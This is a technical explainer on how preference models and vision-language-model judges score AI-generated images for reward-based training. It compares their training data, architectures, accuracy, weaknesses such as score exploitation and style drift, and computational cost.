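A preference model learns from examples what nobody can write down as a rule, such as whether a picture looks good. Its developers collect people's ratings of images or choices between them, then train a network that already relates images to text so that its scores match those labels as closely as possible. Once they publish the model, anyone can use it to score a picture in a fraction of a second without asking a person. But its users also inherit the developers' decisions about who labelled the images, what question they answered and which images they saw.

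### Ratings without a prompt

The simplest widely used model is the aesthetics predictor from LAION, an organisation that publishes very large image collections and wanted to pick out the attractive pictures in one of them. Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, describes it as predicting how much people said they liked an image on a scale from 1 to 10. CLIP converts the image into a list of numbers called an embedding. The predictor multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

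$$r(x) = w \cdot E_{\text{img}}(x) + b$$

The formula does not include the prompt, so a good picture of a dog gets the same score whether the user asked for a dog or a cat.

Black and colleagues used this predictor as a reward for Stable Diffusion 1.4, with the names of 45 common animals as prompts. The base model produced naturalistic images of the animals. As training raised the score, the images turned into artistic drawings, although no prompt included a request for a drawing.

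The ratings behind the predictor probably explain most of this. EleutherAI's *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions* contains over 176,000 ratings that users of an image-making bot gave to AI-generated pictures they had requested. Black and colleagues give the same figure for the predictor's training data and note that the highest-rated images mostly contain artwork. A linear formula fitted to such ratings gives positive weight to features that artwork shares, and the weights are the same for every prompt. The generator can therefore raise its score for any animal by making the picture look more like art.

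The ratings may not be the whole explanation. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) lists a second data source for the predictor, a collection of rated photographs, so its data were not all artwork. Black and colleagues also saw pictures become cartoon-like under a reward for matching the prompt, which suggests that the base model contributes to the drift. The drawings are also not clearly a mistake, since the raters did like artwork. But asking raters how much they like a picture doesn't separate how well it is made from how popular its style is, and a developer who wants better wildlife photographs needs that distinction.

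### From choices to scores

Later developers mostly asked people to compare two images made for the same prompt. This avoids the problem that one person's rating of 7 may be another's 5. The developer then has to turn the choices into scores, and the standard method is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952.

The model gives each image a positive strength and assumes that an image's chance of winning a comparison is its share of the combined strength. Writing the strength as $e^r$ keeps it positive for any score $r$. For images A and B made for prompt $c$,

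$$P(A \succ B \mid c) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

The second step divides the top and bottom by $e^{r_A}$. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any gap between scores into a probability.

Training looks for the network weights $\phi$ that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If the choices are independent, their joint probability is a product. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the sum into a loss to minimize:

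$$L(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x^+, c) - r_\phi(x^-, c)\big)\big]$$

Here $x^+$ is the image the person chose and $x^-$ is the one they rejected. Suppose the network scores two images 1.2 and 0.2. The gap is 1, so the predicted chance that a person chooses the first is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%. If the person chooses it, the loss is $-\ln 0.73$, or 0.31. If they choose the other image, the loss is $-\ln 0.27$, or 1.31.

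| Chosen score minus rejected score | Predicted chance of this choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| −3 | 5% | 3.05 |

The gradient of the loss with respect to the chosen image's score is $-(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted chance of the choice. Training therefore pushes the score up, with a gradient of magnitude 0.27 if the network gave the choice a 73% chance and 0.73 if it gave it a 27% chance. Pairs that the network already orders confidently and correctly have almost no effect.

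The loss depends only on the gap between two scores for one prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every castle picture would not change the loss, so the choices don't show whether a castle with a score of 3 is better than a dog with a score of 2. The group-relative update avoids this problem because it compares pictures made for the same prompt. The formula also converts the gap between two pictures for one prompt into a predicted win rate. A PickScore gap of 0.1, the size of the average rise after Flow-GRPO's training on text, corresponds to a win rate of about 52%.

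A single score per image also forces preferences into one ranking. Groups of people can have circular preferences, in which most choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, and no set of scores can reproduce these. In *Multimodal LLMs as Customized Reward Models for Text-to-Image Generation*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried a variant that can represent circular preferences. It gives each image two numbers, $(u, v)$, and replaces the score gap with $u_A v_B - v_A u_B$. The variant predicted choices better in their experiments, but it only compares pairs, so they also trained an ordinary Bradley–Terry version for uses that need a score for each image.

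### Who chooses, and between which images

For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) hired annotators through a data-labelling company. The prompts came from DiffusionDB, a public collection of Stable Diffusion users' prompts, and each had four to nine images. An annotator rated every image for match to the prompt, visual quality and harmlessness, then ranked the images. Without ties, ranking four images gives six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine gives 36. In two months, the annotators produced 136,892 pairs for 8,878 prompts.

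*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected preferences from the people who wrote the prompts, whereas a hired annotator has to guess what the writer wanted. Users of its free web app typed a prompt, received two images and picked one or declared a tie. The app replaced the rejected image with a new one, and the user could pick again. PickScore's training set contains 583,747 of these judgments, from 4,375 users and 37,523 prompts. For a tie, the loss uses a target of 50% for each image, which pulls the two scores together.

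Open participation skewed the data toward some prompts. Wu and colleagues found that 34.9% of the entries in Pick-a-Pic use a prompt that occurs more than 50 times. Kirstain and colleagues reduced the influence of these prompts by weighting each example in inverse proportion to its prompt's frequency.

For HPSv2, Wu and colleagues went back to hired labellers and used images from nine generators, plus real photographs. Earlier collections came mainly from Stable Diffusion and its variants. They also used ChatGPT to rewrite the DiffusionDB prompts, because users had filled them with style words. About 15% of the original prompts named the artist Greg Rutkowski, and 28.5% included "artstation", the name of an art website. The dataset has 798,090 choices by a team of 57 people. In the training set, each group of four images was ranked by only one annotator.

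*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) updated the collection with images from newer generators, such as FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3. The updated collection contains 1.08 million images and 1.17 million comparisons. To qualify, annotators had to match the answers of 20 professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. Between 9 and 19 people then judged each pair, and only pairs with very high agreement went into the training set. Another part of the data came from users of Midjourney, a commercial image service, choosing one of four pictures for themselves.

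The new collection also includes 57,759 high-quality photographs, meant to show the model an upper limit of quality. Ma and colleagues chose them with an aesthetic predictor, keeping the top 10% in each category, so an older model's scores helped determine which photographs set that limit for the new one.

### The network that produces the score

PickScore and HPSv2 are versions of CLIP with further training. One half of CLIP converts the prompt into an embedding, and the other half does the same for the image. The score is the inner product of the two embeddings, multiplied by a constant. Such models are small and quick to train; Kirstain and colleagues trained PickScore in less than an hour on eight A100 graphics processors. But the prompt and image are combined only in that final product, and Zhou and colleagues point to earlier evidence that CLIP treats a prompt much like an unordered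 bag of words, which makes complex relations between objects hard to check. HPSv2 also shrinks each picture to 224 by 224 pixels and accepts at most 77 tokens of text (words or parts of words), so fine detail and the end of a long prompt can be lost.

ImageReward uses BLIP, another image-and-text network, in which the text and image features interact before a small network computes the score. Xu and colleagues found that BLIP quickly overfitted their data, so they kept some of its layers fixed. Increasing the number of training prompts from 1,000 to 8,000 raised accuracy only from 63.1% to 65.1%.

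HPSv3 uses a much larger network, the vision-language model Qwen2-VL with 7 billion parameters. To measure the effect of the choice of network, Ma and colleagues trained three networks under the same conditions. On their own test, CLIP predicted 63.5% of human choices, compared with 66.3% for a 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL and 76.9% for the 7-billion-parameter version. On the three older tests, the small Qwen2-VL did slightly worse than CLIP. The gain therefore seems to require a large vision-language model.

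HPSv3 also uses a different loss. For each image, it predicts a bell curve of scores with average $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$, then calculates the preference by averaging the Bradley–Terry formula over both images' curves. If two images have average scores of 1.2 and 0.2 and each has a spread of 1, the predicted preference for the first is about 68%, compared with 73% if the spreads were zero. The network can therefore predict a weaker preference for a pair that people might judge differently. The change added 0.6 percentage points on the new test and 2.2 on PickScore's, far less than the larger network did.

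A vision-language model can also give its judgment as text. Wang, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation*, trained UnifiedReward to pick the better of two images or grade a single one. They applied the ordinary text-prediction loss only to the answer. Of their roughly 236,000 training samples, about 69,000 concern generated images, and the rest cover video and answers to questions about images or videos. They hoped that learning to understand images would help the model judge them. For some of the generated-image samples, at least three annotators gave a grade from 1 to 5 and marked whether each element of the prompt was present. *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) introduced a successor that writes out its reasoning on several aspects of the image before it answers.

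The latest approach builds a preference model from an image generator. In *DiT-Reward*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) started from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, reasoning that a network that can draw a prompt must contain information about what a good picture of it looks like. Like most current generators, it works on a compressed form of the picture called a latent. They add a little noise to the latent, because the generator was trained on noisy ones, and pass it through the network with the prompt. They then average the internal features at four depths and feed them to a small network that outputs the score. They train the model with a plain Bradley–Terry loss on the same data mixture as HPSv3.

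DiT-Reward still predicted 72.3% of choices on the HPSv3 test when only the small network on top was trained and the generator was left unchanged, compared with 77.6% when both were trained. If the generator being steered uses the same kind of latent, DiT-Reward can score the latent without first turning it into pixels. Scoring a latent takes 54 milliseconds per image, compared with 89 for HPSv3. Starting from pixels takes DiT-Reward 154 milliseconds and considerably more memory.

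| Model | Labels | Network | Reads the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetics predictor | 176,000 ratings | Linear layer on CLIP | No |
| ImageReward | 136,892 comparisons | BLIP | Yes |
| PickScore | 583,747 judgments, including ties | CLIP | Yes |
| HPSv2 | 798,090 comparisons, 645,090 of them for training | CLIP | Yes |
| HPSv3 | 1.17 million new comparisons, plus older data | Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters | Yes |
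| UnifiedReward | About 236,000 samples, 69,000 on generated images | Vision-language model | Yes |
| DiT-Reward | Same mixture as HPSv3 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Yes |

### How often the models predict a person's choice

Yang and colleagues compiled accuracy figures for nine models on four test sets. Each figure is the percentage of pairs in which the model gave the higher score to the image that people chose:

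| Model | HPSv3 test | HPSv2 test | PickScore test | ImageReward test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, no preference training | 48.6 | 65.1 | 60.8 | 57.1 |
| Aesthetics predictor | 59.9 | 76.8 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| ImageReward | 58.6 | 74.0 | 61.1 | 65.1 |
| PickScore | 65.6 | 79.8 | 70.5 | 61.6 |
| HPS (first version) | 63.8 | 77.6 | 66.7 | 61.2 |
| HPSv2 | 65.3 | 83.3 | 63.8 | 65.7 |
| MPS | 64.3 | 83.5 | 63.1 | 67.5 |
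| HPSv3 | 76.9 | 85.4 | 65.1 | 66.8 |
| DiT-Reward | 77.6 | 85.6 | 66.7 | 67.0 |

The PickScore test allows ties and gives half a point when only the person or only the model calls a tie, so random guessing scores 56.8%. The aesthetics predictor does no better.

A score of 67% can be close to the best possible, because people often disagree. Xu and colleagues found that two of their annotators agreed on 65.3% of pairs. On the HPSv2 test, two people agreed 78.1% of the time, and HPSv2 matched the human choice more often than that. A model trained on many people's choices can do this by learning the average taste, which predicts a stranger's choice better than another individual's taste does. On PickScore's own test, human experts got 68.0%, slightly less than the model, but these experts were friends and colleagues of the researchers and could not know what the user who wrote the prompt had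 in mind.

The columns also show that models tend to do better on tests that resemble their training data. PickScore has the best result on the PickScore test but scores about nine points lower on ImageReward's. HPSv3 and DiT-Reward lead by more than ten points on the HPSv3 test, whose images resemble much of their training data. The older models' results on that test are still informative because it includes pictures from newer generators. None of them scores above 66%, and CLIP without preference training does slightly worse than chance. A developer who steers a current generator with PickScore or HPSv2 relies on a model trained on pictures unlike the ones it has to score.

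Ma and colleagues reported that HPSv3 scored 72.8% on the PickScore test, which would make it the best model there. Yang and colleagues got 65.1% when they ran the published HPSv3 model through the official PickScore procedure, and at that score it would no longer rank first. One possible reason for the gap is that the two evaluations treated ties differently.

These averages probably overstate how well the models work during steering. In HPSv2's data, the two images in a pair always come from different sources, and some sources are much better than others. When Wu and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion 2.0 with GLIDE, a much weaker generator, two annotators agreed 93.1% of the time and HPSv2 matched people's choices 98.8% of the time. When they compared Stable Diffusion 2.0 with version 1.4, the figures fell to 65.2% and 72.0%. In a group-relative update, every picture in a group comes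 from the same generator and prompt, so the pairs are at least as close as these. Dividing by the standard deviation then amplifies the preference model's mistakes.

### What the labels leave out

Annotators choose between images without recording why, so the score mixes how well an image matches the prompt with how good it looks. The labelling instructions help set the balance. HPSv2's guide told annotators to put looks first. If one image was clearly more attractive, or the other was badly distorted, they had to choose the better-looking image even when the other fitted the prompt better. In one example, for the prompt "A cat with two horns on its head", the winning picture shows a cat with elf ears instead of horns, because the alternative is blurry and has structural faults. Annotators were to put the match with the prompt first only when the pictures looked about equally good.

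This rule is sensible for ranking the output of 2023 generators, which often distorted their subjects, but it sets the wrong priority for a developer who wants a generator to follow prompts more closely. PickScore's labellers had no such guide, but Kirstain and colleagues also noticed that their model sometimes scores the better-looking image higher than the more faithful one.

Safety is largely missing too. Zhou and colleagues report results on MJ-Bench, a test that checks separately whether a model picks the safer image of a pair, the one with fewer visual faults, and the one that matches the prompt better. Leaving out ties:

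| Model | Match with prompt | Safety | Visual faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetics predictor | 52.7% | 53.6% | 92.5% |
| ImageReward | 64.7% | 38.7% | 81.8% |
| PickScore | 64.6% | 42.2% | 89.6% |
| HPSv2.1 | 70.1% | 41.3% | 93.5% |
| Zhou and colleagues' model | 66.2% | 92.1% | 91.2% |

The three models that learned from comparisons pick the unsafe image more often than the safe one. ImageReward has the lowest result because its loss uses only the final ranking, not the harmlessness ratings its annotators gave every image. The model in the last row has a separate set of add-on weights for each quality, including one trained on images labelled safe or unsafe. Its result shows that a preference model can detect unsafe content if its training labels identify it.

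Pooling the labels removes differences between people. If half the labellers choose the muted version of each picture and the other half choose the bright one, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when both versions get the same score. Brightness then has no effect on the score, although every labeller cared about it. HPSv3's training set also leaves out most pairs on which its annotators disagreed, which makes the labels more reliable and keeps matters of taste out of the data.

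Recovering individual tastes requires a record of who made each choice. Pick-a-Pic has this record, and *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses it to fit and test personal rewards for the 631 users with the most comparisons, setting aside 50 of each person's choices for the test. HPSv2's data can't be used this way because Wu and colleagues did not track which annotator made which choice. They also warn that their 57 annotators may have biases; 37 were between 25 and 35 years old, and none had special training in art.

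Some tasks hardly appear in the data. Wu and colleagues mention logos and graphic design, which have their own standards of quality. Comparisons of two pictures also can't capture some properties. A choice between two poor images doesn't show that both are poor. And since the model scores each picture separately, it doesn't penalize a generator for repeating the same attractive portrait for every request.

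### Plain pictures and rich ones

Pictures contain far more than their prompts describe. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation*, found that existing models can give a higher score to a plain image that covers the prompt than to a richer one with details the prompt doesn't mention. They argue that training on such scores helps weak generators, which still have to learn to match the prompt, but can make strong ones produce sparse and less attractive pictures.

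They explain the effect with an approximation of how CLIP scores an image $v$ for a text $t$:

$$\text{CLIP}(v, t) \approx \frac{I(v; t)}{\sqrt{I(t)\,\big(I(v; t) + I(v \mid t)\big)}}$$

Here $I(t)$ is the information in the text, $I(v;t)$ is the information that image and text share, and $I(v \mid t)$ is the image's remaining information, such as texture, background and atmosphere. Suppose a prompt carries 4 units of information. A plain image conveys 3 of them and adds 5 of its own, which gives $3/\sqrt{4 \times 8}$, or 0.53. A rich image conveys all 4 and adds 12, which gives $4/\sqrt{4 \times 16}$, or 0.50. The rich image matches the prompt better but scores lower. Nobody can measure these quantities directly in a picture, so the formula is only a possible explanation of the pattern. It also describes CLIP before preference training, and that training can partly correct the fault.

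The effect appears smaller in measurements than the argument implies. In one test, a fast version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 generated images from the original prompts and from versions expanded by a language model. The richer images from the expanded prompts scored lower on every existing model in the comparison that takes the prompt as input, but the preference models' scores fell only slightly, from 0.955 to 0.914 on ImageReward and from 22.03 to 22.01 on PickScore. The aesthetics predictor, which does not use the prompt, scored the richer images higher.

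In a second test, the researchers took pairs from Pick-a-Pic and added a third image to each, which a newer generator had made from an expanded prompt. PickScore ranked the new image above the users' preferred image in 75.4% of cases, HPSv2 in 71.6% and ImageReward in 58.0%, so the existing models still favoured the richer image more often than not. The researchers ranked the new image first by rule, without collecting votes on each pair, so the remaining cases count as errors even though some users may have wanted the plain version.

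The same rule affects the result for their replacement models. ICT stops rewarding or penalizing an image once its match with the prompt passes a threshold, so extra detail doesn't lower the score. HP scores the image alone. Together, they ranked the new image first in 100% of cases, but they were trained on data in which it always ranked first, so they may just have learned to recognize the newer generator's images. On pairs that users had judged, the combination predicted 66.4% of choices, while PickScore predicted 74.8%.

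The training runs are a more direct test of the claim about strong generators. Ba and colleagues steered the fast version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 with each reward, using DRaFT, and measured the results on GenEval:

| Reward used in training | Overall | Colours | Attribute binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| CLIP | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| PickScore | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
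| HPSv2 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| ImageReward | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| ICT | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| ICT and HP combined | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.58 |

Using plain CLIP as the reward ruined the generator. PickScore made it worse at colours, while HPSv2 and ImageReward did no measurable harm on GenEval. GenEval doesn't measure richness, though. In the sample pictures, the researchers report that HPSv2 and ImageReward changed little, while PickScore added detail and distorted style and colour. These observations only partly fit their theory.

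Ten annotators compared pictures for 300 prompts. They preferred those from the generator trained with ICT and HP to the base model's 67% of the time and to the PickScore version's 71% of the time. HP doesn't take the prompt as input, yet the generator trained with HP alone beat the base model 71% of the time. For a generator that already follows simple prompts well, a reward for appearance may therefore help more than another reward for matching the text, provided something else keeps the picture on the subject.

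## Scoring images by asking a vision-language model questions

A developer can ask an existing vision-language model (VLM) about a quality that no rule can check and no published preference model covers. The question defines the reward, so changing "Are there four giraffes?" to "Would this picture suit a children's book?" changes the reward without new labels. The developer also has to decide how to turn the VLM's answer into a number, and this choice affects the result as much as the question does.

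### Captioning the picture

Black and colleagues tried this in 2023. They showed each generated picture to LLaVA, an open VLM, and asked what was happening in it. LLaVA returned a short description, and a program called BERTScore measured how much of the prompt the description covered. BERTScore turns each word into a list of numbers that depends on the words around it, so words with similar meanings get similar numbers. For every word $w$ in the prompt $c$, it finds the most similar word $u$ in the description $d$, and it averages these similarities:

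$$r = \frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{w \in c}\; \max_{u \in d}\; \text{sim}(w, u)$$

If the prompt is "a dolphin riding a bike" and the description mentions only a dolphin in the sea, "riding" and "bike" have no close match, so the score falls. Extra details in the description barely lower the score, because the sum includes only the prompt's words.

The prompts combined 45 common animals with three activities: riding a bike, playing chess and washing dishes. As training went on, the pictures followed the prompts much more closely. The score rose less strikingly, because a small change in BERTScore can correspond to a large difference in meaning. The base model never produced a dolphin riding a bike. Training on that prompt alone would probably have failed, because no picture would have earned a higher score for getting it right. Pictures for that prompt improved because the generator learned about riding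 bikes from prompts with other animals.

Nearly all the pictures also became more like cartoons or artwork, although the reward was not designed to encourage this. Black and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The base model's training images probably show animals doing human activities more often in illustrations than in photographs, so a generator that moves towards such scenes also moves towards their usual style. Alternatively, LLaVA may recognize the content of simple cartoons more easily and so give them higher scores. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because it used one base model and one VLM. A VLM that better recognizes the content of photographs would help only if the second explanation is right.

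A further test used prompts of the form "n animals", with a number in place of n. The generator learned to write the number into the picture instead of drawing that many animals. One picture showed eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas". LLaVA reads text in images as well as recognizing objects, so the lettering alone can lead it to describe six turtles, which matches the prompt. An object detector would avoid this error because it counts boxes and ignores lettering.

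### The probability of a "yes"

A caption may leave out the very detail that matters. Asking about the prompt directly avoids this. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, put the whole prompt into one question, such as 'Does this figure show "the moon is over the cow"?', and asked for a yes or no. They did not use the answer itself. Before a VLM writes a word, it assigns a probability to every word it could write next, and their score, VQAScore, is the probability of "Yes":

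$$r(x, c) = P(\text{"Yes"} \mid x,\, \text{question}(c))$$

The probability a VLM assigns to "Yes" carries more information than its one-word answer. If it gives "Yes" a probability of 0.95 for a correct picture and 0.70 for a wrong one, it would answer "yes" to both, but the probabilities still rank the correct picture higher. This matters because VLMs can have a strong bias towards answering "yes". On one set of questions whose correct answer was "no", LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" 80% of the time.

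Those questions came from Winoground, a test in which each item has two pictures and two captions that use the same words in a different order. A method gets an item right only if it matches both pictures and both captions correctly:

| Method | Items fully correct |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 16.7% |
| HPSv2 | 4.0% |
| PickScore | 6.8% |
| ImageReward | 12.8% |
| List of small questions, answered by LLaVA-1.5 | 15.5% |
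| VQAScore with LLaVA-1.5 | 29.8% |
| VQAScore with a VLM that Lin and colleagues trained | 46.0% |
| People | 85.5% |

The preference models did worse than chance. Splitting the caption into small questions did not help either, partly because the language model that wrote them produced nonsense such as "is the someone talking angrily?". These figures are from 2024, and both the question-writing models and the VLMs have improved a great deal since then. VQAScore's advantage also depends on the captions being hard. On the prompt-matching part of MJ-Bench, which uses more ordinary image pairs, Zhou and colleagues report that VQAScore chose correctly 63.8% of the time excluding ties, slightly less often than PickScore and much less often than HPSv2.1.

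A single probability doesn't show what is wrong with a picture. *DEPICT* (2026) keeps VQAScore's question about the whole prompt and adds a series of narrower questions, each scored by the VLM's answer probability.

### Checklists

*TIFA* (2023) introduced an early version of the narrower questions. From the prompt, it generates $N$ questions whose correct answers $A_i$ follow from the text. A VLM then answers them by looking at the picture, and the score is the share it gets right:

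$$r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[A_i^{\text{VLM}} = A_i\big]$$

When this score serves as a reward, a language model can write the questions once for each prompt and store them, so that only the VLM has to run during training. Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Arena-T2I Hard*, give the example "A red cat sitting on a blue chair", which becomes five yes/no questions. Five possible pictures would score as follows:

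| Picture | Cat? | Cat red? | Chair? | Chair blue? | Cat sitting on chair? | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cat sitting on a blue chair | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.0 |
| Red cat standing beside a blue chair | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 0.8 |
| Grey cat sitting on a blue chair | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.8 |
| Grey cat standing beside a green chair | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | 0.4 |
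| Blue chair, no cat | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | 0.4 |

The second and third pictures get the same score, although one has the wrong pose and the other the wrong colour. In the last two rows, a picture with no cat ties with one that has both objects in the wrong colours. A group-relative update treats tied pictures identically, even though their faults differ. A developer who cares more about a missing cat than a grey one has to give more weight to the question about whether a cat is present.

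The fraction can also be too high. If the chair has a red cushion and there is no cat, a VLM asked whether the cat is red may answer "yes". Ban and colleagues prevent this by recording which questions depend on others. When the answer to "Is there a cat?" is no, the program marks the cat's colour and pose as failed without asking about them. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with and without this rule, adding PickScore to the reward both times. A VLM judge compared the two models' pictures for 1,000 new prompts, and the version trained without the rule won 45.8% of the comparisons. Replacing the tailored questions with 15 general ones, such as whether the key objects are present, also had a modest effect, lowering the win rate by 3.4 percentage points.

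Since every question counts equally, whoever writes the list also decides how much each part of the image counts. A prompt with ten details about a robot and one about the background produces a reward that mostly measures the robot. Making the list longer can also make the score less accurate. *OmniVerifier-C1* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared its checklist model's scores with reference scores on 200 test samples. The average error was 0.083 with at most 10 questions, 0.039 with 11 to 20, and 0.072 with 21 to 30. Long lists tended to include redundant questions or add requirements that weren't in the prompt. For a red apple on a table, the list might include a question about whether the apple is a fruit.

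Scores also depend on which model writes the questions. Ban and colleagues had two language models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4, write questions for the same prompts and used each set to score 11 image generators. The overall rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.99 between the average scores, but within a single prompt the correlation averaged only 0.67. Averaging over hundreds of prompts can hide this disagreement in a leaderboard. A group-relative update, however, compares pictures one prompt at a time, so the choice of question writer could noticeably change which pictures it reinforces.

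### Partial credit or all or nothing

A stricter checklist reward gives a 1 only when the picture passes every question. The OmniVerifier-C1 work calculates how much information this loses. Let $q_k$ be the share of a generator's pictures that pass exactly $k$ of $K$ questions. Among pairs of pictures that pass different numbers of questions, the all-or-nothing reward ranks this share correctly:

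$$\frac{2\,q_K(1 - q_K)}{1 - \sum_{k=0}^{K} q_k^2}$$

Suppose there are five questions, and 10% of pictures pass all five, 30% pass four, 30% pass three, 20% pass two and 10% pass one. Two random pictures pass different numbers of questions 76% of the time. The strict reward gives them different scores only when exactly one passes all five, which happens 18% of the time, so it ranks only 18/76, or about 24%, of the differing pairs. The fraction of questions passed ranks all of them correctly, but only because this calculation defines quality as the number of questions passed and assumes that the VLM answers every question correctly.

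In training, the fraction also did better. Liu and colleagues steered three generators with each kind of reward and measured the results on GenEval:

| Generator | Base model | All-or-nothing reward | Fraction passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Qwen-Image-2512 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The two rewards came from separately trained versions of an 8-billion-parameter VLM, so the comparison changes the judge as well as the scoring method. Partial credit is still the better default because its advantage was consistent across three generators.

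*LatentUM* (2026) multiplies the probabilities of the correct answers. If a picture has a probability of 0.95 on each of five questions, the product is 0.77. If one probability drops to 0.1, the product falls to 0.08, while the average would fall only from 0.95 to 0.78. One clear failure therefore lowers the score sharply, as in the all-or-nothing version, but imperfect pictures still get different scores. The image generator answers the questions itself, because it can also interpret pictures.

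### Judging one picture or comparing two

A VLM can also compare two pictures, as in Pref-GRPO. Comparing is often easier than giving each picture an absolute grade, but the number of comparisons grows quickly. Comparing every pair in a group of 24 pictures takes 276 judgments, instead of 24 for grading each picture separately. VLMs may also favour whichever picture comes first or second, and asking about each pair in both orders to cancel this out doubles the number of judgments to 552.

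OmniVerifier-C1 uses "pairwise" in a different sense, comparing the generated picture with a known correct one. Liu and colleagues tested this on visual puzzles, in which an image-editing model has to draw the route through a maze or fill in a small Sudoku grid. A judge that sees only the attempt has to solve the puzzle itself before it can check the answer, so it can go wrong at either stage. With the solution in front of it, it only has to compare. The editing model first learned from examples, and the researchers then steered it with one judge or the other:

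| Puzzle | After learning from examples | Steered by single-image judge | Steered by comparison with solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 56.8 | 67.8 | 85.3 |
| Sudoku | 63.6 | 77.7 | 90.0 |
| Word search | 37.4 | 50.9 | 62.2 |
| View of a 3D structure | 42.9 | 52.2 | 69.3 |

Comparison also did better on the other two kinds of puzzle and on harder versions of all six. The gains were smaller on two broader image-editing tests, where overall scores rose from 11.7 to 15.0 and from 62.4 to 65.2.

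This is strong evidence for puzzles with one right answer, but weak evidence for ordinary prompts. Many different pictures correctly show a red cat on a blue chair, and a judge that compared each attempt with one of them might penalize a good alternative. A reference can still help when the question is whether something has changed. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) checks each image on its own for faults such as garbled text, but compares it with the base model's picture to detect a drift towards photorealism.

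### Errors, ties and cost

A checklist score is reliable only if the model answers the questions correctly. *Arena-T2I Hard* compared models' answers with a person's answers to 1,810 questions about 100 generated pictures. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the person on 93.0% of the questions, and Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on 91.9%. Always answering "yes" would have achieved 70%, because the pictures met most requirements. An older open model, Qwen3-VL-32B, answered "yes" about 11 percentage points too often. It was correct on 99% of the requirements that the pictures met but only 49% of those they failed, so a generator that leaves out a requested detail would still get credit for it about half the time.

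Small models can do much worse without further training. On 200 yes/no questions that Liu and colleagues labelled by hand, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL matched the labels 67.0% of the time. Their training raised this to 94.0%, but it also made the model a custom-trained judge.

Even at 92% accuracy, a model that answers 18 questions about a picture gets about one and a half wrong on average, and each wrong answer moves the score by 1/18. The scores of similar pictures may differ by no more than that, so a couple of wrong answers can reverse their order. A wrong answer can also remove credit for other questions that depend on it. One test prompt asked for a god under a peepal tree with green leaves. Gemini 3 Flash found the tree when it answered each question separately, but missed it when it answered the whole list at once, and the picture then lost credit for the green leaves too.

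Ties are a separate problem, common when the VLM answers in words or whole-number grades. Zhou and colleagues found that such judges often failed to separate the two pictures in an MJ-Bench pair. EvalAlign, which writes out its grades, picked the picture that matched the prompt better in 64.6% of the pairs it separated but only 11.7% of all pairs, which implies that it tied about four in five. On safety, GPT-4o was right on every pair it separated, yet it scored only 35.3% when ties counted as mistakes. VQAScore hardly ever tied, because two pictures almost never get exactly the same probability, but it can still rank them in the wrong order.

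Reading a probability can also save time, because the VLM doesn't have to write anything. Zhou and colleagues measured the average time per evaluation:

| Judge | Output | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-score | Probability of an answer | 0.26 |
| Zhou and colleagues' trained model | Score from internal features | 0.35 |
| ImageGuard | Written answer | 0.85 |
| VQAScore | Probability of an answer | 2.81 |
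| LlavaGuard | Written answer with reasons | 4.30 |
| EvalAlign | Written answer with reasons | 7.01 |

At these speeds, scoring the 1,152 images in one Flow-GRPO round on a single processor would take about five minutes with the fastest judge and about two and a quarter hours with the slowest.

Sending a whole checklist in one request avoids multiplying the computation by the number of questions. Ban and colleagues found that this gave the same answer as separate requests 93.8% of the time and was slightly more accurate. The judge can still need more hardware than the generator. Their typical setup ran Qwen3.5-27B on 40 H200 GPUs, while training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium took eight. The extra computation is easiest to justify for questions about content. When Ban's team replaced PickScore with a checklist about lighting, composition and other aspects of appearance, computation rose about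 tenfold and the results got slightly worse.

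## Reward models trained for a particular experiment

Sometimes no existing scorer measures the quality a developer wants. For example, nobody has a formula for a well-formed hand, published preference models reflect the average taste of their annotators, and a vision-language model may overlook a malformed hand. The developer can then collect labels for the task and train a reward model on them.

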